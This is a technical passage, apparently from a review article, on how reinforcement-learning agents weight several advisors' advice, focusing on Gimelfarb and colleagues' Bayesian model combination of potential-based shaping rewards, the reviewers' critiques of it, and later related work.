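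The weight also depends on the choice of loss. If η = 1 and the loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability that an advisor's model gave to what the agent then observed, the exponential weight is the product of those probabilities. Bayesian model combination computes its posterior weights from the same product.

### Keeping, discarding or reversing

A designer can also set cut-offs, so that the agent follows advisors above one value of C, ignores those in the middle and reverses the advice of those at the bottom. Log-odds weights have a similar effect without cut-offs, as does *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, which learns a trust value that can be negative.

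Bai and colleagues discard every advisor whose estimated reliability is below 0.5 instead of reversing its votes. Malicious advisors who realize that the agent reverses their votes can start reporting correctly, and the agent will then turn their correct answers into wrong ones. Reversal is also ambiguous when there are more than two options, because rejecting A doesn't determine whether to choose B or C.

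Even with honest advisors, a cut-off at 0.5 is risky when the record is short. An advisor with C = 0.6 gets four or fewer of its first ten labels right about 17% of the time, and a rule that then reversed its labels would make a useful advisor harmful. Ignoring advisors whose estimates fall in a wide middle band prevents this. Doing so loses little accuracy when there are few advisors, because an advisor near 0.5 contributes so little, but it can lose much more when there are many. A plain majority of 101 independent advisors, each with C = 0.55, is right about 84% of the time, and a rule that discards every advisor below 0.6 would discard all of them and lose that accuracy.

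### Why a short record should shrink the weight

Suppose the agent has checked five labels from an advisor and four were correct. The plug-in estimate of C is 0.8, which gives a weight of 1.39. But five labels are weak evidence, because an advisor with C = 0.6 gets at least four out of five right a third of the time.

If the agent starts with a uniform prior, which treats all values of C as equally likely, its belief after five labels is Beta(5, 2). The average of ln[C/(1 − C)] over this distribution is 1.08, well below 1.39. Mean-field variational inference uses this average. For a single new label, the weight should be lower still, at 0.92, because the probability that the label is correct is the mean of C, 5/7, which has log-odds of 0.92.

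| Correct labels | Plug-in weight | Mean of the log-odds | Log-odds of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | infinite | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 4 of 5 | 1.39 | 1.08 | 0.92 |
| 8 of 10 | 1.39 | 1.22 | 1.10 |
| 40 of 50 | 1.39 | 1.35 | 1.32 |
| 400 of 500 | 1.39 | 1.38 | 1.38 |

Guo and colleagues' trust score includes the same correction. With α units of evidence for an advisor, β units against, and a base rate of one half, trust is (α + 1)/(α + β + 2), which is again 5/7 when four of five units favor the advisor. The system also tracks uncertainty separately as 2/(α + β + 2), which starts at 1 and falls as evidence comes in.

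Averaging over C makes the agent more cautious only if the prior is cautious. With the Beta(90, 10) prior from the crowd-labelling experiments, the same record gives a weight of about 2.15, well above the plug-in 1.39.

The first row of the table is the worst case, since a single correct label gives an advisor infinite weight. For very short records, Berend and Kontorovich replace the log-odds with Ĉ − ½, where Ĉ is the share of correct labels. This weight never exceeds ½, but it undervalues an excellent advisor. Once the estimates are accurate, it lets five advisors with reliability 0.6 outvote one with reliability 0.99, whereas log-odds weights would require twelve.

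They also give a condition under which plug-in log-odds are safe. For five advisors with C = 0.8, about 2,700 checked labels from each advisor guarantee, with 95% confidence, that every weight is within 0.5 of its true value. This is a worst-case bound, and a normal approximation gives an estimate of about 170. Both figures assume that the agent knows for certain which labels were correct, so an agent that infers this from its own partly learned policy needs more.

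### Shares and absolute weights

A log-odds weight has a meaning that doesn't depend on the other advisors in the pool. For example, a weight of zero always means that the agent ignores the advisor. Many methods instead divide each weight by the total, which gives shares that sum to one and only express how the advisors compare with each other.

The system of Guo and colleagues uses both a voting rule and a Bayesian rule, which respond differently when every advisor's trust falls. The voting rule adds up the trust of everyone who said "right" and divides by the trust of everyone who answered. Suppose two advisors say "right" and one says "wrong". If all three have a trust of 0.9, the voting rule gives "right" a probability of 0.67. If all three have a trust of 0.51, the probability is still 0.67, because the common factor cancels. The Bayesian rule, which multiplies probabilities, gives 0.90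 in the first case and 0.51 in the second.

The system blends the two results, weighting voting by the advisors' average uncertainty. Voting therefore dominates at first, and the Bayesian rule takes over as evidence accumulates. The system needs voting to get started because, while everyone's trust is still 0.5, the Bayesian rule always returns 0.5, which is too indecisive to change anyone's trust. In the simulations, the blend significantly outperformed its rivals in 487 of 900 comparisons. Voting did slightly better when C was below 0.75 and all the advisors were equally reliable, which left no differences for the weights to reflect.

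An advisor's share of the total weight is most misleading when every advisor is bad. Suppose two advisors are wrong on 60% and 70% of their labels, and their weights are exponential with η = 0.1. After 500 labels, their losses are about 300 and 350, and the first advisor holds 99.3% of the total weight even though a coin flip would be more accurate.

Adding a *null advisor* to the pool fixes this. It gives no advice and loses half a point per label, the same as a coin flip would lose on average. After 500 labels it has lost 250 points and holds 99.3% of the trust, so the agent acts almost entirely without advice. A good advisor that joins the pool later can take trust back from the null advisor.

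For scores, it is less clear what the null advisor should predict. It could be the constant-zero advisor in Gimelfarb and colleagues' grid-world pool, since a score of zero in every state adds no shaping reward. But an agent that judges advisors by observed returns would wrongly come to trust this advisor when good advice is most useful. In the column, every return is 0 until the agent first reaches the goal, so the constant-zero advisor predicts all of them perfectly.

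The alternative is to keep the shares, which set each advisor's relative weight, and multiply all advice by a separate coefficient between 0 and 1. This coefficient sets how much the agent listens to advice overall. It must depend on how well the advice has worked, so it can't follow a fixed schedule of decay.

### What happens to learning when the weight falls

*Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* measured how much reward an agent loses as the weight of the advice it receives falls. The task was a 12×12 frozen lake in which a fifth of the cells were holes. An episode earned 1 point if the agent reached the goal and 0 otherwise. The agent received all its advice before the first of its 10,000 episodes. Each result is the total reward averaged over 30 runs, so it equals the average number of episodes in which the agent reached the goal.

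The advisor rated cells from −2 to +2, and each rating came with an uncertainty u. For the strongest ratings, the advice multiplies the odds of stepping into a hole by u and the odds of stepping onto the goal by 1/u, before the agent rescales its probabilities. This gives the advice a log-odds weight of ln(1/u), the same weight as a label from an advisor with C = 1/(1 + u). At u = 1 the advice has no influence, as *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Dagenais and David, 2024) notes about the earlier version of the method.

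The advisor was a program in the first two result columns and one of the researchers in the last two. Both knew the map. An agent without advice scored 698.

| u | Equivalent C | Program, all cells | Program, holes and goal | Person, 10% of cells | Person, 5% of cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 1.00 | 9,900 | 9,915 | 9,768 | 8,051 |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 9,686 | 8,949 | 8,538 | 5,288 |
| 0.4 | 0.71 | 7,974 | 5,216 | 6,121 | 2,135 |
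| 0.6 | 0.63 | 5,094 | 2,178 | 3,489 | 2,247 |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 1,503 | 524 | 1,126 | 1,109 |

The score of 524 is lower than the agent's score without advice. This is probably noise, since Dagenais and David ran almost the same experiment and the same setting scored 878, against 607 without advice.

The 2025 study reports that no advised agent differed significantly from the unadvised one at u = 0.6 or above. This is plausible for the smaller gaps but hard to reconcile with the figure of 5,094. A gap of about 4,400 points over 30 runs would be significant even if every run had either succeeded or failed completely.

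The advice stayed equally good throughout this experiment. The researchers set u by hand while the advisor knew the whole map, so the table shows how much an agent loses by giving good advice too little weight. At u = 0.8 the agent treats correct advice roughly as if it came from an advisor with C = 0.56, and most of the benefit disappears, as it did in Griffith and colleagues' test of an underestimated C. Underestimating an advisor may be safer than overestimating one when several advisors vote, but an agent with only one good source of advice loses a lot by it.

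*Improving interactive reinforcement learning* is older but tests the effect of advice that is actually wrong more directly. A simulated robot had to wipe a table, with seven possible actions and 53 states, and some mistakes ended the attempt with a penalty of −1. A previously trained agent recommended an action on a quarter of the steps. The researchers varied how often the recommendation was correct (C, from 0.25 to 1) and how often the learner followed it (*learner obedience*, O, from 0 to 1), and trained 100 learners.

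With perfect advice, an obedience of 0.25 was enough for learners to do much better than they did alone. With C = 0.75, the benefit disappeared, and more frequent advice made the results slightly worse. When the advice was poor, learners with an obedience of 0.25 did much better than those who always obeyed.

Obedience is an overall coefficient of the kind described above, and its weakness is that it ignores the advisor's record. At C = 0.75, a fully obedient learner carries out wrong advice on one step in 16. Lowering obedience to 0.25 reduces this to one step in 64, but the learner also follows only a quarter as much correct advice. The researchers suggest starting with high obedience and lowering it as the learner gains experience.

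The learners also wasted information, because they either followed a recommendation or ignored it. With seven actions, advice becomes worthless at C = 1/7, not 1/2. If the advisor's errors fall evenly on the other six actions, a recommendation with C = 0.75 favors the recommended action over any other by 18 to 1, a log-odds weight of 2.89. Even at C = 0.25 the ratio is 2 to 1. A learner that added this evidence to its own estimates could have gained from the same advice that ruined the attempts of learners who always followed it.

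## Bayesian model combination of several experts' value estimates

In Gimelfarb and colleagues' method, advisors score states, and each advisor is judged by how close its scores come to the returns that the agent collects. After every return, the agent runs a short update that uses this comparison to weight all its advisors at once.

### What the agent believes about the weights

Each of N advisors supplies a potential function Φᵢ. The agent looks for a good weight vector w = (w₁, …, w_N), whose entries are nonnegative and sum to 1. The set of all such vectors is called the *simplex*, which is a line segment for two advisors and a triangle for three. The agent holds a probability distribution over the simplex, so it can be fairly sure that one advisor deserves more weight than another but unsure how much more.

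To learn about w from a return, the agent needs a model of where returns come from. In this model, chance picks one advisor with probabilities w, and the return is then a draw from a normal distribution centred on that advisor's score. Nobody thinks that rewards really arise this way, but the model lets the agent calculate how well each advisor predicted a return. If the agent collects a return d from state s, the *evidence* for advisor i is the density

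eᵢ = Normal(d; mean Φᵢ(s), variance σ̂²)

The mean is Φᵢ(s) because the ideal potential function is V\*. The action doesn't appear in the formula, so a bad move can count against an advisor who scored the state correctly.

The variance σ̂² is the sample variance of all the returns so far, and it is the same for every advisor, state and action. The researchers chose this because separate estimates would be impractical in large tasks. It also means that a comparison of two advisors depends only on their squared errors and the overall spread of the returns:

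e₁/e₂ = exp{[(d − Φ₂(s))² − (d − Φ₁(s))²] / (2σ̂²)}

Suppose the agent receives a return of 0.9 in cell 2 of the column, σ̂ is 0.4, and two advisors had scored the cell at 0.9 and 0.5. The likelihood ratio is exp(0.5), or 1.65 to 1, in favour of the first advisor. If the second advisor were inverted and had scored the cell at −0.9, the ratio would be about 25,000 to 1.

Bayes' theorem then gives the new distribution over weight vectors:

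new π(w) ∝ (w₁e₁ + … + w_N e_N) × old π(w)

A weight vector becomes more probable if it puts high weight on the advisors who predicted the return well. The update mixes the advisors' evidence for each return, then multiplies the results across returns. Bayesian model averaging instead multiplies each advisor's evidence across returns separately.

To get advice out of this distribution, the agent averages over everything it is unsure of. Given the advisor, the expected return is just that advisor's score, so the average over all weight vectors reduces to

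Φ̂(s) = E[w₁]Φ₁(s) + … + E[w_N]Φ_N(s)

The advice depends only on the mean weights. An agent that has no information about two advisors will therefore use the same Φ̂ as an agent that is certain they deserve equal weight. The two agents differ in how much the next return will change their mean weights.

### Replacing the posterior with a Dirichlet

Each return multiplies the distribution by a sum of N terms, so after t returns there are Nᵗ products. Merging like terms helps, but with five advisors and 200 returns there are still about 70 million distinct terms, too many for an agent that learns while it acts.

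After every return, Gimelfarb and colleagues therefore replace the exact posterior with a *Dirichlet distribution*, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two options. It has one parameter αᵢ per advisor, which acts like a count of the returns the advisor has explained. The mean weight of advisor i is αᵢ/α₀, where α₀ is the sum of the parameters. A larger α₀ means the agent is more certain about the weights.

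The replacement uses *moment matching*: the agent calculates a few averages of the exact posterior and picks the Dirichlet that has the same ones. The mean weights of the exact posterior are

mᵢ = αᵢ(eᵢ + e·α) / [(e·α)(α₀ + 1)], where e·α = e₁α₁ + … + e_Nα_N

This is easier to read after some rearranging. Let kᵢ = eᵢαᵢ/(e·α), which is the probability, given the return, that advisor i was the one that chance had picked. It works as advisor i's share of the credit for the return, and the shares sum to 1. Then

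mᵢ = (αᵢ + kᵢ) / (α₀ + 1)

So the advisors share one unit of credit for each return. Advisors get more of it if they predicted the return well or already had high counts.

The means fix the ratios between the new counts but not their total, so the agent also needs a second moment. For advisor 1, the average of w₁² under the exact posterior is

s₁ = α₁(α₁ + 1)(2e₁ + e·α) / [(e·α)(α₀ + 1)(α₀ + 2)]

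and the new counts follow from

new α₀ = (m₁ − s₁) / (s₁ − m₁²), new αᵢ = mᵢ × new α₀

These steps make up the first of the paper's two algorithms. It takes the old counts and the evidence, computes the N means and one second moment, solves for the new total, and multiplies the total by the means. The amount of computation grows in proportion to N, the number of advisors.

Any advisor's second moment could replace s₁. In the experiments, the researchers used the advisor with the largest variance, s − m², to avoid numerical problems in the division. With three or more advisors, this choice affects the result slightly because no Dirichlet matches all the second moments. If α = (1, 1, 1) and e = (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), the first advisor's second moment gives a total of 3.30 and the second advisor's gives 3.49. The mean weights are the same in both cases.

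### One update worked through

Take two advisors with α = (1, 1), which treats every split of the weight as equally likely, and a return with evidence e = (0.9, 0.1). Then e·α = 1 and α₀ = 2, and the means are

m₁ = (1 + 0.9)/3 = 0.633 and m₂ = (1 + 0.1)/3 = 0.367

The second moment is s₁ = 1 × 2 × (1.8 + 1)/(1 × 3 × 4) = 0.467. The new total is (0.633 − 0.467)/(0.467 − 0.401) = 2.54, so α becomes about (1.61, 0.93).

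The second advisor's count has gone down, although no advisor receives negative credit. If the agent added the credit to the counts, it would get (1.9, 1.1), which has the same means but a total of 3. Moment matching gives a smaller total because the agent isn't certain which advisor explained the return.

With e = (1, 0) there is no such doubt. The means are 2/3 and 1/3, the second moment is 0.5, and the new total is 3. So α becomes (2, 1), which adds one count to the first advisor and none to the second. With e = (0.5, 0.5) nothing changes, because the return doesn't distinguish between the advisors. Nothing changes with e = (0.01, 0.01) either, where both advisors predicted the return equally badly, because the formulas use only the ratios of the evidence.

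A surprising return can even reduce the agent's certainty. Suppose α = (10, 1) and e = (0.1, 0.9), so the more trusted advisor did much worse. The counts become about (8.7, 1.2), and their total falls from 11 to 9.9. The agent moves some trust to the second advisor and will respond a little more to the next return.

With only two advisors, the exact posterior is easy to calculate, so we can check the approximation against it. The table repeats e = (0.9, 0.1) three times.

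| Returns so far | α after matching | Mean weight of advisor 1 | Exact mean weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.61, 0.93) | 0.633 | 0.633 |
| 2 | (2.31, 0.90) | 0.720 | 0.720 |
| 3 | (3.06, 0.88) | 0.777 | 0.775 |

The first two rows agree exactly because the mean after the second return depends only on the two moments that the first update preserved. Errors begin with the third return and are small here.

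The update also lowers a poor advisor's weight slowly. Suppose the three advisors who scored cell 2 at 0.9, 0.5 and −0.9 start with one count each. After the return of 0.9, their mean weights are 0.41, 0.34 and 0.25. The return was 25,000 times less likely under the inverted advisor's estimate than under the best advisor's, but the inverted advisor's weight only fell from 1/3 to 1/4, the lowest a single return could take it. This protects a good advisor from one freak return, but it also makes the starting counts matter a lot, as they did for the Beta distributions over C.

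### The learning loop

The second algorithm wraps this update around an ordinary reinforcement learner. For each episode, the agent goes through these steps:

1. Average the advisors' scores with the current mean weights to get Φ̂.
2. Turn Φ̂ into a potential-based shaping reward F.
3. Play and learn from one full episode with F added to the own reward, and record each state with its return.
4. For each recorded state and return, update σ̂², compute the evidence for every advisor, and run the posterior update.

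Step 3 can use almost any learner, because the weights affect it only through the reward. Gimelfarb and colleagues say that the resulting reward leaves the best policy unchanged, since Φ̂ is a potential function. They also allow updating the weights after every step, but warn that this takes more care.

The return in step 4 should come from the agent's own reward. In the column, perfect scores make the composite reward 0 for every correct move, so an agent that summed composite rewards would shift trust from the perfect advisor to the constant-zero one.

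The paper defines the return as the learner's new estimate of future reward, which Q-learning and SARSA (two standard learning rules) build from one reward plus the current Q-value of the next step. Q-values learned with shaping already contain some of the advice, so they are a poor independent check on it. The paper's published code instead uses the observed return, also called a *Monte Carlo* estimate.

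The returns within one episode also overlap. The return from step 10 is the reward at step 10 plus the discounted return from step 11, so the two are nearly the same observation. The update still counts them as separate evidence, so a 200-step episode can add 200 units of credit for a single attempt at the task. Confidence in the weights can therefore grow much faster than the experience justifies.

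### The experiments

The researchers tested the method on two small tasks. The first was a 5×5 grid in which the agent had to collect flags in a fixed order. The agent lost 1 point for every move and 2 for an invalid move, with γ = 1 and at most 200 steps per episode. The second was CartPole, a standard task in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The agent earned 1 point for each step the pole stayed up, with γ = 0.95 and at most 500 steps.

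Each task had five advisors. In the grid-world heuristic, c is the number of flags collected so far. In the CartPole heuristic, θ is the pole's angle from the vertical in radians.

| Kind of advisor | Grid world | CartPole |
|---|---|---|
| Computed values | V\*, the optimal value function | a small pre-trained neural network |
| Heuristic | −22(5 − c − 0.5)/5 | 20(1 − \|θ\|/0.2618) |
| Zero | 0 everywhere | 0 everywhere |
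| Random | between −20 and 20 | between −20 and 20 |
| Negated | −V\* | minus the network's score |

The researchers tested three learners on each task: tabular Q-learning, tabular SARSA and deep Q-learning, which replaces the table with a neural network. They averaged results over 100 runs for each tabular method and 20 for deep Q-learning. For comparison, they trained agents that used only one of the five advisors throughout. They chose the learning settings by hand to work well with every advisor.

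In the grid world, most of the weight went to V\* with all three learners, and the combined agent performed almost as well as one advised by V\* alone. This is a good result for an agent that starts without knowing which advisor to trust. If the weights start equal, V\* and −V\* cancel in the first episode, and the agent gets a fifth of the heuristic plus a fifth of the random scores. The heuristic was about as helpful as V\* for the tabular learners, but V\* was considerably better in deep Q-learning.

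However, the grid world may have been an easy test. Bad play early on favours whichever advisor is most pessimistic, and here the two most pessimistic advisors were also the accurate ones. For example, an untrained agent that uses all 200 steps without an invalid move collects returns from −200 at the start to −1 at the end, with a standard deviation of about 58. With that value of σ̂, a return of −150 favours an advisor who predicted −20 over one who predicted +20 by about 6 to 1. A return of −20, which matches the first advisor's prediction exactly, favours that advisor by only 1.3 to 1.

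The CartPole results are more surprising, because the simple heuristic proved a better advisor than the trained network. Gimelfarb and colleagues explain that the network was both biased and noisy, while the heuristic tracks the actual goal of keeping the pole upright. The tabular learners made matters worse for the network by dividing the continuous task into 162 states, which lost some of the detail that its scores depended on. The researchers take the learned weights as a sign that the method is sensitive to this kind of error. (They show the weights only as curves, so it is hard to say exactly how large the difference was.)

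Another advantage of the heuristic was that its scores were on the same scale as the returns. With γ = 0.95, an agent that earns 1 point per step forever has a return of 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, which is the score the heuristic gives an upright pole. A heuristic of 1 − |θ|/0.2618 would rank the states in the same order, but its scores would be at most 1, so it would look like a poor predictor of returns.

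Judging potential functions by their predictions can penalize a useful advisor. In the grid world, where γ = 1, adding 10 to all of an advisor's scores doesn't change the shaping rewards between ordinary states, because the 10 cancels. The advisor is just as useful to the agent as before, but the posterior update now treats it as wrong by 10 points everywhere. The weights therefore reflect how well an advisor predicts returns, which is related but not identical to how much it speeds up learning.

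*Off-Policy Shaping Ensembles in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) had already called the scaling of potentials a challenging problem in general. Its method trains one learner on the task's own reward and one on each shaping reward, all from the same experience, and lets them vote on the action instead of averaging their scores. In its tests with three shaping rewards, the vote matched or beat the best single one at every stage. This method requires a full learner per advisor, whereas Bayesian model combination needs only one learner in total.

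### What the reviewers objected to

The conference published three reviews of Gimelfarb and colleagues' paper. Two of the reviewers commented again after reading the researchers' reply, and their later comments give some idea of what it settled.

The first reviewer objected to the paper's description of moment matching as a way to minimize the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The Dirichlet that minimizes this divergence has the same averages of ln wᵢ as the exact posterior. The algorithm matches the averages of wᵢ and of one wᵢ², which is a different approximation.

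The reviewer was right, and the published paper acknowledges that matching the logarithms has no closed-form solution and would need an iterative calculation at every update, which is too slow for an agent that learns as it goes. The evidence for the shortcut comes from Omar's 2016 doctoral thesis on moment matching, which the reviewer also cited. Omar studied how to estimate the mix of topics in a document from its words. When the word frequencies of each topic are known, this is the same mathematical problem, with topics in place of advisors and words in place of returns. In a two-topic example, the two methods gave very close estimated means, but matching the ordinary moments took 56 seconds and matching the logarithms took about 30 minutes.

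Omar also proves that the shortcut gives the same moments as exact Bayesian inference from at least one starting distribution, provided that no observation has zero probability. But that starting distribution depends on data the agent hasn't seen yet, so nobody could have chosen it as a prior. The KL objection still seems minor compared with the problem of overlapping returns, which affects the evidence itself and would remain even with an exact posterior.

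All three reviewers wanted more experiments. One asked for tasks with sparse rewards, where shaping should help most. The request was fair because both tasks in the paper give a reward on every step. In a task like the column, the sample variance stays at 0 until the agent first reaches the goal, so the evidence formula breaks down unless the programmer sets a minimum variance. Another reviewer called the simulations "meager" even after the reply, and looked forward to more in the final version. The published paper still has only the grid world and CartPole.

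The third reviewer asked what would happen with nine bad advisors and one good one, or with no good advisors. The paper tests neither case, but the update formula gives part of the answer. If ten advisors start with one count each and every return gives full credit to the good one, that advisor reaches half of the total weight after 8 returns and 90% after 80, which is less than one long episode. The weights change much more slowly when the evidence is weak. If each return favours the good advisor by only 1.06 to 1, the first return raises its weight from 0.1000 to 0.1005. Nine bad advisors are therefore manageable when the returns clearly separate them from the good one, but nobody has shown how often they do. If no advisor is good, the weights still have to sum to 1, so the bad advisors share all of the weight.

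The same reviewer questioned the formula for Φ̂. The formula gives the true expected return only if some weighted average of the advisors' scores equals the true value. If two advisors score cell 2 at 0.3 and 0.5, no weighted average of their scores can reach a true value of 0.9. The method also can't reverse an inverted advisor, since that would take a negative weight. Reviewer 3 wanted the paper to state this assumption, but the derivation still doesn't state it.

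A deeper complaint was that the agent doesn't try to find out which advisor is right. It picks actions from its Q-values, with some random moves for exploration, and the advisors are judged on the resulting returns. Suppose two advisors agree on cells 2 and 3 but disagree about cell 1. Only a return from cell 1 can distinguish between them, but the agent has no reason to go there. The reviewer pointed to BOSS, a 2009 algorithm that samples several possible models of the task and chooses actions that either yield a good return or rule out some of the models. The published paper cites BOSS but doesn't compare its method with BOSS or any other way of combining advisors.

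The researchers' reply did persuade Reviewer 3 on one point. The reviewer had thought that the advisors supplied rewards directly, and accepted that convergence is guaranteed with potential functions. This guarantee applies to the agent's final policy but doesn't show that the weights settle on the best advisors, and Gimelfarb and colleagues list a rigorous analysis of the posterior's convergence as future work.

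### The error in the code

The researchers also released their code as *Bayesian Reward Shaping Ensemble Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gimelfarb, Sanner and Lee, 2018). According to the notes on a later version, they fixed "a critical error in the training loop": the code had computed the Monte Carlo estimates for the posterior update in the wrong order. They also removed notebooks with outdated experiments.

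The notes don't describe the error further, but the order of calculation could matter. Returns are usually computed backwards from the end of the episode, since each return includes the one after it. For a perfect run from cell 1 of the column, with rewards of 0, 0 and 1, working backwards gives the correct returns of 0.81, 0.90 and 1. Running the same calculation forwards gives 0, 0 and 1, so the constant-zero advisor would look perfect in two of the three cells. In CartPole, a forward calculation would give the highest returns just before the pole falls, which would reverse the evidence about the angle.

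It is unclear whether the published results came from code with this error. If they did, the weight curves are unreliable, and so are the learning curves, because the weights determine the shaping reward. In the grid world, V\* gained most of the weight, which is a sensible outcome and some evidence against a severe error in the published runs, but doesn't rule one out. Anyone who wants to build on the numbers should rerun the experiments with the corrected version. There seems to be no independent replication.

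### What came after

Later work has used the posterior update more for exploration than for combining advice. Gimelfarb, Sanner and Lee (2020), in *ε-BMC*, used it to set ε, the probability that an agent tries a random action. Their two "advisors" are both built from the agent's own Q-values. One assumes that the agent will take the next action with the highest Q-value, and the other averages over all next actions equally. The weight of the second advisor becomes ε.

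This version improves on the evidence formula by treating the variance of the returns as unknown and averaging over it, which replaces the normal distribution with a Student t-distribution. The t-distribution has heavier tails, so a return far from every prediction has less effect. The researchers argue that this suits reinforcement learning, where the Q-values keep changing. They acknowledge that returns from different states and actions depend on one another, so the model's assumption of independence is probably false.

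*ε-BMC* has a convergence theorem, which the 2018 paper lacks. If ε starts at one half or below, it never increases, so it must converge. But the proof doesn't carry over to real advisors. The "return" in this algorithm is the weighted average of the two predictions, so it is always closer to the prediction of the model with more weight. That model then gains more weight whatever the environment does. When advisors are judged on outside rewards, their weights can move in either direction.

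The experiments covered the same grid, CartPole and a supply-chain task, with 100 runs of each. The adaptive ε matched or beat most hand-tuned schedules, though it was slightly slower than the best alternative in two of the tabular tests. The starting counts mattered more than the other settings. For the tabular learner, the researchers began with about 1 count per model in the grid world, 10 in CartPole and 1,000 in the supply chain. This suggests that anyone applying the update to advisors would also have to tune these counts for each task. *Dealing with uncertainty* (2023) later used the same rule in deep recurrent Q-learning, where the agent's network has a memory of earlier observations.

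In their next work on advice, the researchers let the weights depend on the situation. A single weight vector can't represent advisors who are useful in different parts of the task, which one reviewer had asked about. Gimelfarb, Sanner and Lee (2020), in *Contextual Policy Transfer In Reinforcement Learning Domains Via Deep Mixtures-of-experts*, consider the current state when choosing among policies from earlier tasks.

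*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes two other Bayesian shaping methods that handle uncertainty differently. In Marom and Rosman's (2018) method, the agent starts with prior beliefs about rewards, and the influence of these beliefs, good or bad, shrinks as real observations accumulate. In Bayesian model combination, however, the weights always sum to 1, so the advice as a whole never fades. In the method of Ma and colleagues (2025), the agent draws shaping rewards from Beta distributions over its success rates. These rewards vary a lot at first and become steadier with more data, but there is no proof that they leave the best policy unchanged.

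Bahrpeyma also compares adaptive shaping methods and finds that none of them both selects its shaping signal by measured performance and keeps the best policy exactly unchanged. He thinks the design most likely to do both is one that learns the potential function and keeps the form of the shaping reward fixed. The 2018 algorithm follows this design, since it learns only the weights inside Φ̂. However, it does not quite select by performance, because it checks whether an advisor predicted the returns, not whether the advice improved them.

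Two papers from 2025 address parts of the problem without potential functions. The method in *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* merges advice into the policy with a rule that gives the same result whatever order the advice is merged in, so it allows any number of advisors. But the agent doesn't learn the uncertainty of the advice from returns.

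*Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) comes closer to addressing what the agent should do to learn more. It studies bandit problems, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs, with no states to move between. An expert works on the same problem, and the agent can see the expert's results. In each round, the agent must choose to learn from either its own result or the expert's, but not both. The paper gives tighter bounds on the agent's losses, based on how much information the expert's data contains. However, its expert knows the true structure of the problem, so the agent never has to judge whether the expert is reliable.

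## What different combining rules assume about the advisors

Bayesian model combination is one way to combine advice from several advisors into one recommendation. Every such rule relies on an assumption about how the advisors relate to the truth and to each other. If that assumption is false, the agent can do worse than if it had trusted every advisor equally.

| Rule | Assumption about the advisors |
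|---|---|
| Model averaging | One advisor is right about everything, but the agent doesn't know which |
| Model combination, stacking | Some fixed mixture of the advisors fits best |
| Multiplying probabilities | Each advisor brings separate evidence |
| Voting among learners | Most learners rank the actions well |
| Matching goals | Some mixture of the advisors' goals is close to the agent's own |

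### One right advisor or a mixture

In *Bayesian model averaging*, the agent assumes that a single advisor's model produced all the returns. It multiplies each advisor's evidence over the whole record and uses the resulting posterior probabilities as weights. *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination* (Minka, 2002) calls this "soft model selection". The agent spreads its trust only because it can't yet tell which advisor is right, and as the record grows, it puts nearly all the weight on one advisor.

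Minka's example has three overlapping circles, each of which labels the points inside it "o" and the points outside it "x". A point's true label is "o" if it lies inside at least two circles, so a majority vote is always right. Bayesian model averaging instead shifts the weight to whichever circle fits the data slightly better, and its accuracy falls as more data arrive. Even if two circles have error rates of 20% and 19.99%, the one with the lower rate eventually gets all the weight.

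Suppose there are two advisors, A and B. On a fraction p of returns, the evidence is 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, and on the rest it is 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B. With p = 0.7, ten returns typically split seven to three. Averaging multiplies the odds in favor of A by 9 seven times and divides them by 9 three times, so A is ahead by 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1.

Under model combination, the agent looks for the weight w on A that makes the whole record most probable. The mixture gives a probability of 0.1 + 0.8w to a return that favours A, and 0.9 − 0.8w to one that favours B. Over a long record, the average log-probability is highest when the first of these equals p, so

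w = (p − 0.1) / 0.8

With p = 0.7, the weight settles at 0.75, as it does under Gimelfarb and colleagues' Dirichlet update. At that weight, A gets 96% of the credit for a return that favours it and 25% for one that doesn't, which averages to 75% when weighted by how often each occurs.

The mixture also predicts better. The geometric mean of the probabilities it gives to the returns is 0.54, compared with 0.50 for an even split and 0.47 for A alone. Averaging therefore started from a reasonable even split and became almost certain of A, which predicts worse.

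Averaging can also put nearly all the weight on the wrong advisor. If p is 0.51, there is about a one in four chance that B is ahead after 1,000 returns, and even the smallest lead, 501 to 499, would give B 99% of the weight. Combination settles on a weight of about 0.51 for A, since the two advisors are about equally useful. It gives A all the weight only when p reaches 0.9, which is how often returns would favour A if A's model were correct.

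Minka's remedy applies Bayesian inference to linear combinations of models instead of single models. Monteith, Carroll and colleagues tested this on 50 classification data sets in *Turning Bayesian Model Averaging Into Bayesian Model Combination*. They trained ten decision trees on random resamples of each data set and gave each tree a raw weight of 1, 2 or 3, which makes 59,049 combinations. They weighted each combination by its posterior probability. A second version drew the combinations from a Dirichlet distribution and repeatedly shifted that distribution towards the best ones found so far.

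| Method | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Single tree | 82.37 |
| Equal vote of ten trees (bagging) | 82.79 |
| Boosting | 83.62 |
| Model averaging | 81.64 |
| Model combination, fixed grid of weights | 83.93 |
| Model combination, Dirichlet | 84.02 |

The equal vote, model averaging and the fixed-grid combination all used the same ten trees and differed only in how they weighted them. Model averaging did worse than the equal vote because it turns small differences in accuracy into large differences in weight. On 100 examples, a classifier that gets 95 right receives 17 times the weight of one that gets 94 right.

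The evidence that combination beats averaging is good, though two of the data sets account for about a third of the gap. On one of them, averaging scored 31% and combination 60%. Monteith and colleagues say that combination also outperforms boosting, which trains each new tree on the earlier trees' mistakes. The evidence for this is weak, because the difference in average rank was well below their own threshold for significance.

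They also built a task in which one component was exactly right. On this task, averaging had an error of 0.006 and equal weighting had an error of 0.071, so averaging is the better choice when its assumption holds. The grid world of Gimelfarb and colleagues was a little like this task, since V\* was in the pool.

Averaging would also have reduced the bad advisors' weights faster. In the earlier example with three advisors for cell 2, one return lowered the inverted advisor's weight only from 1/3 to 1/4, while averaging would have lowered it to about 1 in 40,000. But this speed makes averaging more sensitive to overlapping returns. If an agent counts one experience 200 times, averaging raises that experience's odds to the 200th power.

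### When no advisor is right

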